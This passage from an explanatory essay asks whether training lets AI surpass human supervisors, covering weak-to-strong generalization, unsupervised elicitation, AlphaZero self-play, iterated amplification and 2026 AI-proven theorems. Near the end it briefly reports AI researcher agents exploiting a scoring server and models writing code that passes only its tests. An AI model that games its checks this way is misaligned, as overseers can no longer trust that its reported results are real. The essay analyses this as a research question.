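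Easy-to-hard generalization doesn't remove the human-simulator worry. On questions that people always get right, a student that reports the truth and one that reports what a human would say give the same answers, so both match all 1,000 labels. Training on clean labels no longer penalises the truthful student, but it doesn't favour it either. The two students' answers differ only on the hard questions, which have no labels. The experiments couldn't expose this problem because people had already answered every hard question in them, so a student that simulated a knowledgeable expert would have done well.

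### Letting the model label its own data

Developers could also leave human labels out. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label its own training examples. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization, looks for a set of labels *D* with a high score on

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) - I(D)$$

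The first part measures how well the model can predict each label $y_i$ from example $x_i$ and all the other labels. The second, $I(D)$, counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Without the second part, the program can get a high score by giving every example the same label.

Suppose the examples are claims about which of two actions is more harmless. One pair compares honesty with lying, and another compares writing correct code with cheating on its tests. Labels that favour honesty and correct code predict each other well because they fit a single idea. Labels that favour lying and cheating would be just as free of contradictions, but the pretrained model assigns them a lower probability.

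The algorithm starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and adds others one at a time, fixing contradictions as it goes. It keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally one that lowers it so that it can escape a bad start. The model then trains on the finished labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. Under this theory, the most coherent labels are those with the shortest description when the pretrained model defines what is simple, so the method amounts to preferring the simplest explanation. The labels add no outside information, so any ability they bring out must come from pretraining.

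On TruthfulQA, a test built around common human misconceptions, a model trained on its own labels was 90.9% accurate, compared with 92.0% for one trained on correct labels. On judging solutions to school mathematics problems, the figures were 77.0% and 78.1%. The TruthfulQA result is directly relevant to the human-simulator worry, because a model that gave popular answers would do badly on that test. Apparently the truth was more coherent under the model than the misconceptions were. But TruthfulQA is public, and Wen and colleagues couldn't check whether the model had seen the test's answers in pretraining.

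The model's own labels also worked much better as examples in a prompt than correct labels to which an equal number of random errors had been added. This seems to conflict with Burns and colleagues' finding that students easily overcome random errors. The amount of data may explain the difference. Their students had about 13,000 examples over which random errors could cancel out, whereas a prompt holds far fewer, 160 in one of these tests.

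### Comparisons with real human labels

Burns and colleagues proposed testing their analogy with real people, such as by having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise a strong model. Their own supervisors were small models, as were those in EleutherAI's work and Anthropic's automated project. *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2025) extended the experiment to tasks closer to those developers would want people to supervise, and found weak-to-strong gains in all three areas. But more realistic tasks don't settle premise 3, which also depends on the kinds of mistakes people make.

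Wen and colleagues compared their method with human labels on Alpaca, a dataset of requests with two possible responses each. Models trained on their own labels predicted which response people preferred substantially better than models trained on human labels. Each human training label came from one person, while the correct answers in the test were the majority verdicts of four people. The result therefore shows an advantage over individual, noisy human labels, but not over human judgement, which also defined the correct answers.

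On Alpaca, labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already trained on human feedback, worked about as well as the human labels. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data used to train GPT-4o may have limited its judgement of helpfulness. If they're right, this is a real example of human labels holding a model back, but a single comparison isn't enough to establish that.

A model most clearly beat people at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. The researchers chose this task to study an ability that pretrained models have and people mostly lack. The correct answers came from the bloggers' self-descriptions, so they didn't depend on the annotators' judgment. Five annotators were right 60% of the time on 100 test pairs. The model reached 80% whether it trained on its own labels or the correct ones, but did significantly worse with the annotators' labels as examples.

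This test comes close to premise 3, and human supervision failed to bring out an ability the model had. But the annotators labelled only 48 training examples and were right on 53.8% of them, barely better than guessing. Labels that poor would teach a student little, no matter who made them, so the failure doesn't show that the model was simulating humans. The model's score of 80% also shows that it had learned from human text to do something the annotators couldn't, but it doesn't show that the new training created any ability.

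In a larger trial, Wen and colleagues had the pretrained model behind Claude Sonnet 4 label 5,000 pairs of responses. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train an assistant. On average, this assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were of higher quality. The scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, so this comparison, unlike the one with the blog posts, had no independent source of right answers.

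### When the most coherent answer is wrong

The same study includes a task designed to defeat the method. The researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to know this rule, and its labels were no better than chance. Coherence can bring out only ideas that are already prominent in the model, and when several are prominent, it may bring out the wrong one.

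*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tests this with misleading cues. Models had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the two, picked at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The character's opinion had the largest effect, as one would expect if models represent human beliefs especially clearly.

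In another test, the models judged political statements. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was true, nearly every method produced labels that followed the speaker's politics more closely than the facts. The methods included unsupervised ones and an easy-to-hard one that learned from simple comparisons of numbers. Combining the two approaches helped only partly. The study replaced Wen and colleagues' full algorithm with a related one that needs less compute and was about as accurate in earlier work. It also didn't test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, so the failures may not extend to all the untested methods.

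The methods also did little to show when a question has no factual answer. When the researchers mixed mathematics problems with statements about what governments ought to do, the models judged the political statements about as confidently as the mathematics.

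## Is AlphaZero a precedent for weak-to-strong training?

In the experiments so far, the labels came from a smaller model, a person or the student itself, all of which make mistakes. AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with even worse training data. It learned only from its own games, and it began by playing at random. Within a day it was superhuman at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). If AlphaZero could improve that much from random play, perhaps a language model can surpass its human supervisors in the same way.

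### From expert games to self-play

AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program to beat a champion, did start from human games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes its two neural networks. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, and the value network estimates who will win. DeepMind trained the policy network to predict expert players' moves, then improved it by having it play against itself. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, says in a RealKM article with the same title as the paper that the network trained on 30 million human moves until it could predict the expert's choice 57% of the time. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in 2016.

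In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) then trained a program, AlphaGo Zero, without human games. It started with random weights. After 36 hours of self-play it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. The team did build in some knowledge: the rules and scoring method, a network designed for a square grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value.

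A larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days on 29 million games. The team compared it with its predecessors on the Elo scale, where a player rated *d* points above an opponent should win a share of games equal to

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A 200-point lead is therefore worth about three wins in four.

| Program | Training data | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | Self-play only | 5,185 |
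| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | Self-play only | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. It beat the strongest professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human data didn't limit it to human level. AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11, but the human games may not explain the difference, because Master also relied on hand-designed board features.

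For a cleaner comparison, the team trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design to predict moves in human games from the KGS server. The player using this network was better at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours. The human-trained network still predicted professionals' moves more accurately, at 54.3% against 49.0%. The self-taught network seems to have been better at predicting who would win professional games. The paper's table lists its squared error as 0.177, against 0.207 for the human-trained network, although a sentence in the text has this the other way round.

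Satinder Singh, a computer scientist who wrote a commentary on the work, concluded that systems based on reinforcement learning can far outperform those that rely on human expertise, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). The comparison is weaker evidence about the human-data ceiling, because the human-trained network learned from amateur KGS games, mostly by players well below the best. Silver and colleagues suggest only that human data "may impose a ceiling", a more cautious claim than Silver later made with Sutton. The openings AlphaGo Zero found are better evidence of new ability. It rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals play, and later played previously unknown variations more often.

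*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi with AlphaZero. AlphaZero dropped rotations and reflections, which don't work for chess, and trained a separate network for each game with almost identical settings. In 100 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It beat Elmo, the shogi champion, by 90 games to 8 with 2 draws, and the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 to 40. It overtook Stockfish after only four hours of training, though with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong.

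### How the loop works

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero merge the policy and value networks into one. For any position, the network gives each move a probability *p* and estimates the result as a value *v*, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60%, B 30% and C 10%. Before choosing, AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows one line of play into the future. At each position along the way, the simulation takes the move with the highest

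$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}}{1+N}$$

*P* is the network's probability for the move, *N* is how many times the search has tried it, and $N_{\text{all}}$ is how many times it has tried any move from that position. *Q* is the average value of the positions the move has led to, and the constant *c* controls how much the search explores. At first the second term favours moves with a high *P*. The term shrinks as the search tries a move more often, so the choice depends increasingly on *Q*. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates *Q* for every move that led there.

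Suppose the search finds a strong reply to A that the network had overlooked. It tries A 300 times, B 1,200 times and C 100 times. Dividing these counts by 1,600 gives new probabilities, written $\pi$, of about 19%, 75% and 6%. The program uses these to choose its move, and plays both sides this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. The result *z* is 1 for every position in which the eventual winner was to move and −1 for every position in which the loser was.

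Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

plus a small penalty for large weights. The first part pulls the network's estimate towards the real result. If the network gave a value of 0.2 to a position from which the player went on to win, the penalty is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second part is cross-entropy, the same penalty as in pretraining, and it pulls the network's 60%, 30% and 10% towards the search's 19%, 75% and 6%. The next search starts from the improved network and so tends to find better moves still.

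Silver and colleagues trained their human-imitating network with nearly the same formula as AlphaGo Zero's, but with the human player's move in place of $\pi$, the search's move probabilities. Both networks learned by imitation, but AlphaGo Zero's imitated the search instead of people.

The network would learn little from imitating the search if the search only considered moves the network already rated highly. The program therefore adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that it sometimes tries moves it would otherwise skip. AlphaGo Zero also had each new version play 400 games against the best version so far, and adopted it only if it won more than 55% of them. AlphaZero dropped this test and kept updating one network.

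### Is the teacher weaker than the student?

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the AlphaGo Zero paper, says that "AlphaGo becomes its own teacher", and the loop does look like weak-to-strong training. Each network learns from games played by an earlier, weaker network and becomes stronger than it. This resembles bootstrapping, in which Burns and colleagues had each model supervise a slightly larger one.

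But AlphaGo Zero's network trains on the moves its predecessor chose after 1,600 simulations of search, not on the predecessor's unaided choices. The final network rated 3,055 on its own and 5,185 with search. Those ratings come from a tournament with five seconds per move, compared with about 0.4 in training, so search probably made less difference during training. Even so, the teacher, which is the predecessor with search, is much stronger than the network that learns from it. A weak-to-strong experiment is meant to produce a student that beats its teacher, and AlphaGo Zero's network would fail by that standard.

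If the search returned the network's own 60%, 30% and 10%, the cross-entropy would already be at its minimum, so minimizing it would not change the network's move probabilities. Zhou and colleagues' self-bootstrapping was close to this, and their student got worse when it trained on its own labels.

Search only partly explains AlphaZero's success, because it relies on the network's estimates to evaluate unfinished games. Those estimates are useful only because training keeps comparing them with real results. If a human expert's opinion of who was ahead replaced the result, the search would steer towards positions the expert overrates, which is the over-optimisation problem seen with reward models. A weak-to-strong student has the same difficulty, since nothing in its training identifies the supervisor's mistakes.

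A game's result is exact but can mislead about a particular position. If a beginner reaches a winning position and then blunders, that position is labelled as lost in the training data. When all the current network's games contain the same blunder, the error is systematic, much like a misconception that all human labellers share. The labellers' misconception doesn't disappear when the student improves, but self-play can correct the network's error. Once search finds the right continuation, the network starts winning from that position, and the new results replace the old ones.

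In Burns and colleagues' chess experiments, PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors, whereas AlphaZero started from random play and went on to beat Stockfish. The systems differ too much in design and computing power for this comparison to isolate the effect of the training signal, but it fits the idea that the signal matters more than the quality of the first teacher. Burns and colleagues considered it cheating to use ground truth to decide when to stop training. AlphaGo Zero's 55% test also used correct outcomes to choose between versions, but this was fair because the rules of Go provide those outcomes automatically.

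AlphaGo Zero is also much clearer evidence of new ability than any weak-to-strong experiment on a pretrained language model. Its weights were random at first, so it had no latent skill at Go for training to bring out. The rules of Go determine which moves win, but working out which ones do takes an enormous amount of computation. Search and self-play do some of this computation, and training stores the results in the network's weights.

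### Iterated amplification

The day after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, Paul Christiano proposed a version of its loop for tasks other than games in his essay *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). The method, called iterated amplification, starts with a weak model. In the amplification step, developers find a way to get better answers by calling the model many times. They then train the model to give those better answers directly, and use the improved model in the next round.

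AlphaGo Zero uses tree search for amplification. For a question-answering system, Christiano suggests having the model break a question into parts, answer each part and combine the answers, or think for longer. Weak-to-strong training lacks this amplification step, which is meant to produce a better teacher before training.

But the amplified answers may still be wrong. Suppose a model gets single steps right 95% of the time, and a ten-step question needs every step to be right. If errors are independent, taking the steps one at a time gives a correct answer about 60% of the time. If the model got only 40% of such questions right when answering directly, training on the step-by-step answers could raise that to nearly 60%. In the next round, the model could split a hundred-step question into ten of these questions, but it would get all ten right only about 0.6% of the time. Taking the most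 common answer from several attempts could help, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently.

Charlie Steiner pointed out this weakness in a comment on Christiano's essay. He wrote that somebody wins a simulated game of Go even if both players move at random, so the program always gets a signal from outside its own judgement. A question-answering model that consults itself gets no such signal. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable.

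His purpose was safety more than capability. He hoped that a system that started out trying to do what people want would keep trying if each improvement preserved that aim. Go can't test this hope, because a Go program that gets better at winning is also doing more of what its developers want. Alex Mennen (2018) points out in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor* that people usually judge a Go program on one scale, without separating its capability from its alignment. Other models could get better at producing persuasive answers without doing more of what their developers want.

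The table compares the three methods.

| | AlphaZero | Weak-to-strong training | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of signal** | Search and the game's result | A weaker supervisor's labels | The model's own answers after extra work |
| **Errors in the signal** | None about who won, but some about individual positions | Mistakes that the student may copy | Mistakes that can build up over rounds |
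| **Improvement step** | Tree search | None before training | Breaking up questions or thinking longer |
| **Limit reached** | Superhuman play, and perfect play in theory | Usually below the strong ceiling | Unknown |

The theory behind AlphaZero's self-play applies to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain that well-designed self-play in these games converges on a strategy that won't lose on average against any opponent if the game is balanced. With enough computing power and memory, self-play could in principle solve any finite game of this kind. Real programs don't get as far as solving such games completely, and not all games are of this kind.

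### StarCraft and the need for human examples

StarCraft II is a video game in which players build up an economy and an army in real time while seeing only part of the map. A player has roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. Like Go, the game has a clear winner, but DeepMind still used human data to train its StarCraft program, AlphaStar, after training AlphaZero without any.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, first trained AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. At this stage it ranked above 84% of human players. It then spent 44 days playing against versions of itself, with a reward for winning and no tree search. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of human players, even though the team limited how fast they could act. Like AlphaGo Master, AlphaStar started from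 human games and still outperformed most of the people who had played them. But it is weaker evidence than AlphaZero of passing human level, because ranking above 99.8% of players doesn't show that it could beat the best.

The team also tested how much the human data contributed. On an Elo scale where a bot that never acts scores 0, an agent trained without human data reached 149, while the game's own "very easy" computer opponent scored 418. Imitation alone reached 936, and reinforcement learning that started from the imitating agent reached 1,020. When the team also penalised the agent throughout training for straying from human play, the score rose to 1,400. Adding a reward for following strategies sampled from human games raised it to 1,540. Starting from human games therefore added 871 points, and continuing to use them during training added another 520.

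Vinyals and colleagues explain this by the difficulty of finding new strategies. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse if it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily. It would have to happen to perform a long and precise sequence of actions to discover that aircraft are worthwhile. Knowing the exact result of each game is little help if the agent never reaches a win it can learn from. The test used one map, one pairing of the game's three races and limited training, so it shows that human data saved a great deal of exploration, but not that learning from scratch is impossible.

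Plain self-play had another problem in StarCraft. Strategy A may beat B and B may beat C, while C beats A, so an agent that trains only against its latest version can keep cycling through the same strategies. In one test, such an agent scored 1,519, almost as high as one that also played against earlier versions. But it won an average of only 46% of games against its toughest past version, compared with 71% for the other agent. The full system used a league of almost 900 past and current players, some of which were trained to find weaknesses in the main agents.

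Developers can also supply human knowledge through the rewards they design. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) note in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* that the developers of a program for Dota 2, another video game, dealt with its huge range of actions by having experts carefully design intermediate rewards. The program didn't need to copy human games, but people still chose which kinds of progress to reward.

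### Diplomacy and human conventions

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them together. One player's army can support another's attack, but only if their orders match exactly, so players have to cooperate even though only one can win outright. In the no-press version they can't talk, and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

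The 2021 study trained an agent, DORA, by self-play with no human data. In a two-player version of the game, DORA took 87% of the points in 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. It still played far from perfectly. A program trained to exploit DORA beat it 90.5% of the time, or 85.8% when DORA did extra search during play.

In seven-player games, DORA did worse than programs that had learned from people. Seven equally good players should each score about 14.3%. One copy of DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program trained on human games, but one SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six copies of DORA. Paquette, Lu and colleagues had trained a weaker program, DipNet, on more than 150,000 human games for *No Press Diplomacy* (2019). Against six copies of DipNet, DORA scored an above-average 22.8%, but SearchBot scored 49.4%.

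These results may partly reflect a mismatch in conventions, not just weak play by DORA. When two players want to attack a third, it may not matter which of them attacks and which supports, as long as they agree. A group does well if its members all follow the same convention, but a player who joins from a group with a different convention will keep making orders that don't match. Even two copies of DORA trained from different random starting points couldn't fit in with each other. One copy playing against six of the other scored 7.5%, and 3.2% when the copies were swapped.

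Bakhtin and colleagues got better results when they started the same kind of training from networks that had learned from human games. The resulting agent scored 36.3% against six copies of SearchBot, although it too did badly against six copies of DORA. The other players in these tests were programs that had learned from people, rather than people.

The 2022 study tested agents against people directly. Its agent, Diplodocus, trained by self-play but also had to stay close to a model of human play. For each player, the program maximised

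$$\text{expected reward} - \lambda \times \text{distance from human play}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for departing from human play. The program drew it from a range of values to represent players who follow human habits more or less closely. The researchers then ran 200 games, each with one bot and six people. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among participants who played more than two games, and an Elo model ranked them first and third among all participants.

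More computing power wouldn't necessarily have solved DORA's problem. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest example. If agents learned to cooperate from scratch and could send each other any messages, they would almost certainly not end up speaking English, and would be poor partners for English speakers. Human data shows which of many workable conventions people use, information that the rules don't contain.

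### When human data is unnecessary

AlphaZero shows that a system can pass human level without learning from people. But the rules of chess, shogi and Go don't only define success exactly. They also let a program play millions of games easily, and they set two players against each other, so there are no partners whose habits it must learn. StarCraft and Diplomacy have exact results too, but AlphaStar needed human games to find good StarCraft strategies within its training budget, and a Diplomacy agent still needs to know how people play. Exact results therefore don't always make human data unnecessary.

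Weak-to-strong methods are for tasks where it's uncertain even whether the result is correct. None of these games is like that, so AlphaZero isn't evidence that flawed labels would take a student past human level. It is a better precedent for training on checkable outcomes, which DeepMind's theorem-proving system AlphaProof and many recent language models use for mathematics and code.

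## Has training on checkable outcomes already passed the ceiling?

In mathematics and programming, as in Go, a program can check the outcome. It can compare a final answer with the correct one, run code against tests, or check a proof step by step, so the training signal doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the work. Developers now train language models on these outcomes. By the end of 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, although developers have published little about how they trained the systems behind the newest proofs.

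### Rewarding attempts that pass a check

Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A model makes several attempts at a problem, a program grades them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. DeepSeek-AI used RLVR to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of the main model in *DeepSeek-R1*. The company started from a pretrained base model and skipped fine-tuning on worked solutions. The prompt told the model to reason before answering but not how to reason.

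The model made 16 attempts at each question. An attempt earned a reward if its final answer matched the known answer or, for programming problems, if its code passed a set of tests. It also earned one for following the required layout. The training algorithm then compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with those of the other attempts at the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

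Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less probable. Suppose, leaving layout aside, that a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, $A_i$ is about 1.7 for each correct attempt and about −0.6 for each wrong one. If only one is correct, its $A_i$ is about 3.9, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all 16 fail, their rewards are equal and training favours none of them, so the model can learn only from problems it sometimes solves.

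Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero made more than five million attempts. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, the American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's responses also grew longer as it began to check its work, try alternatives and write "wait" before going back over a step. Nobody had shown it how to do this during reinforcement learning, although its pretraining text may well have included examples. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

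R1-Zero far outscored the average human entrant, but that doesn't show it beat the best ones. It still needed questions whose answers people had already worked out, although it needed no human examples of reasoning beyond its pretraining text.

A proof checker removes the need for known answers. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind system modelled on AlphaZero. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step, and learns from the results. Few problems existed in Lean, so the team used a version of Google's Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, according to a summary of the paper. Even a mistranslated problem can be useful for training, because Lean can still check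 a proof of the resulting statement.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved one more. Google DeepMind (2024) rated their combined score as equal to a silver medallist's, so the best students still did better. According to Nature Asia (2025), the AlphaProof team acknowledges that the system has limitations on other kinds of difficult problem.

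OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Google's model had some human help. Besides training it with reinforcement learning, Google says it gave the model good solutions to earlier problems and general hints on Olympiad questions, according to a statement quoted in *google and openai get 2025 imo gold*.

### From known answers to open problems

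AI systems have since come close to the maximum score on many tests with known answers. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the FrontierMath benchmark, declared the benchmark's hardest tier saturated in September 2026. But the people who set such problems can already solve them, so even a perfect score shows only that a model can match experts. Open problems are a better test of whether a model can exceed them.

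The problem has to be unsolved, though. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had instead found existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, said he marked a problem "open" when he didn't personally know of a solution.

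Stronger results followed in May 2026, when OpenAI shared an AI-generated disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which had been open for 80 years. That summer, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten more long-standing problems. OpenAI said each solution cost less than $2,000 to find. Willison (2026) points out that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

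On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. An unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published the results it considered significant. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

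OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports. At the end of November, about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). We can't yet count the release as hundreds of established theorems, but if even a modest fraction of the results hold up, they would be a remarkable amount of new mathematics.

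In one of these results, OpenAI's model proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, restricts where a certain function can equal zero, and it implies that prime numbers are spread as evenly as they could be. The model ruled out zeros in part of the region that the full hypothesis excludes. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University reduced the 49-page argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*.

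### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that its theorem exactly matched the version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, and several separately written proof checkers had accepted the proof.

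Much of the code was unnecessary. Other researchers at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo found no errors when he ran the checking software on the shorter version. In late November, Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) described his 265-page account of the ideas, written for human readers, as still incomplete.

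A correct proof counts against the human-data ceiling whether or not people understand it, because the ceiling is a claim about how well a model can perform. Some people doubt that a proof nobody fully understands is much of an achievement. De Toffoli and Duede, for example, argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for.

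A more serious question is how much of the proof was Claude's. Alpöge steered the research towards a promising approach based on a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers, so he replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits he is not yet an expert in those parts. An expert and a model therefore produced the proof together, even if the model did the hardest part.

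Someone may have proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo shared a 900-page draft proof with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Mathematicians are still checking it. If the proof is correct, the hypothesis is not an example of AI solving a problem that no human expert could.

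The October results depend less on human guidance. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from one prompt to a single AI agent. But Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland says people should treat this as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

Together, these results are strong evidence that AI systems have gone beyond what human experts had achieved on some problems. That doesn't mean they are better than the best mathematicians at everything mathematicians do. OpenAI says its model failed on thousands of the problems it attempted, and solving well-posed problems is only part of a mathematician's work.

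The results also bear on the most demanding meaning of "human level", which is everything that people jointly know. The proofs were not part of that knowledge, although they may have drawn only on methods that were. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, writes that the Riemann proof seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics. He compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching further ahead than any person could. Zador isn't a mathematician and his analysis was automated, so his reading is tentative. Even if he is right, Claude went beyond imitating its sources by combining known methods into a proof nobody had found.

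### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean can verify that a proof establishes the theorem stated in a file, but not that the theorem is the one people care about. OpenAI released a Lean proof with its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

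OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics, is more doubtful. The company announced in October that its model had proved that the theory exists mathematically, which is part of another famous prize problem. Peter Woit, in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that the released code proves only a weak form of existence. The official description of the problem excludes that form unless the proof also establishes further properties. If Woit is right, the proof could pass every check in Lean and still not establish what OpenAI claimed.

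The same weakness can affect training. A model rewarded for proving statements will learn to prove them as written, and one rewarded for passing tests may write code that works only on those tests. Anthropic's nine AI researchers similarly exploited their scoring server. With checkable outcomes, people don't need to judge each attempt, but someone still has to choose what to check.

### Did the training add ability?

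The developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero and AlphaProof published their methods, so we know that both systems improved through reinforcement learning on checkable outcomes. Much less is known about the models behind the 2026 proofs. OpenAI hasn't named the model that wrote the October manuscripts, and Alpöge didn't say which version of Claude he used. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad team relied on general-purpose reinforcement learning and on giving the model more computing power when it answered. Later OpenAI models probably use similar methods, but how much each method contributes is unknown.

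Even where the method is public, researchers disagree about what it does. It might give a model new abilities, or it might only make the model use its existing abilities more reliably, which they call sharpening. The dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

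A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of about 92%. Researchers average pass@*k* over many problems and treat the score at high *k* as a test of what a model can do at all.

Suppose a base model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A on 90% of attempts but never solves B.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
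|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

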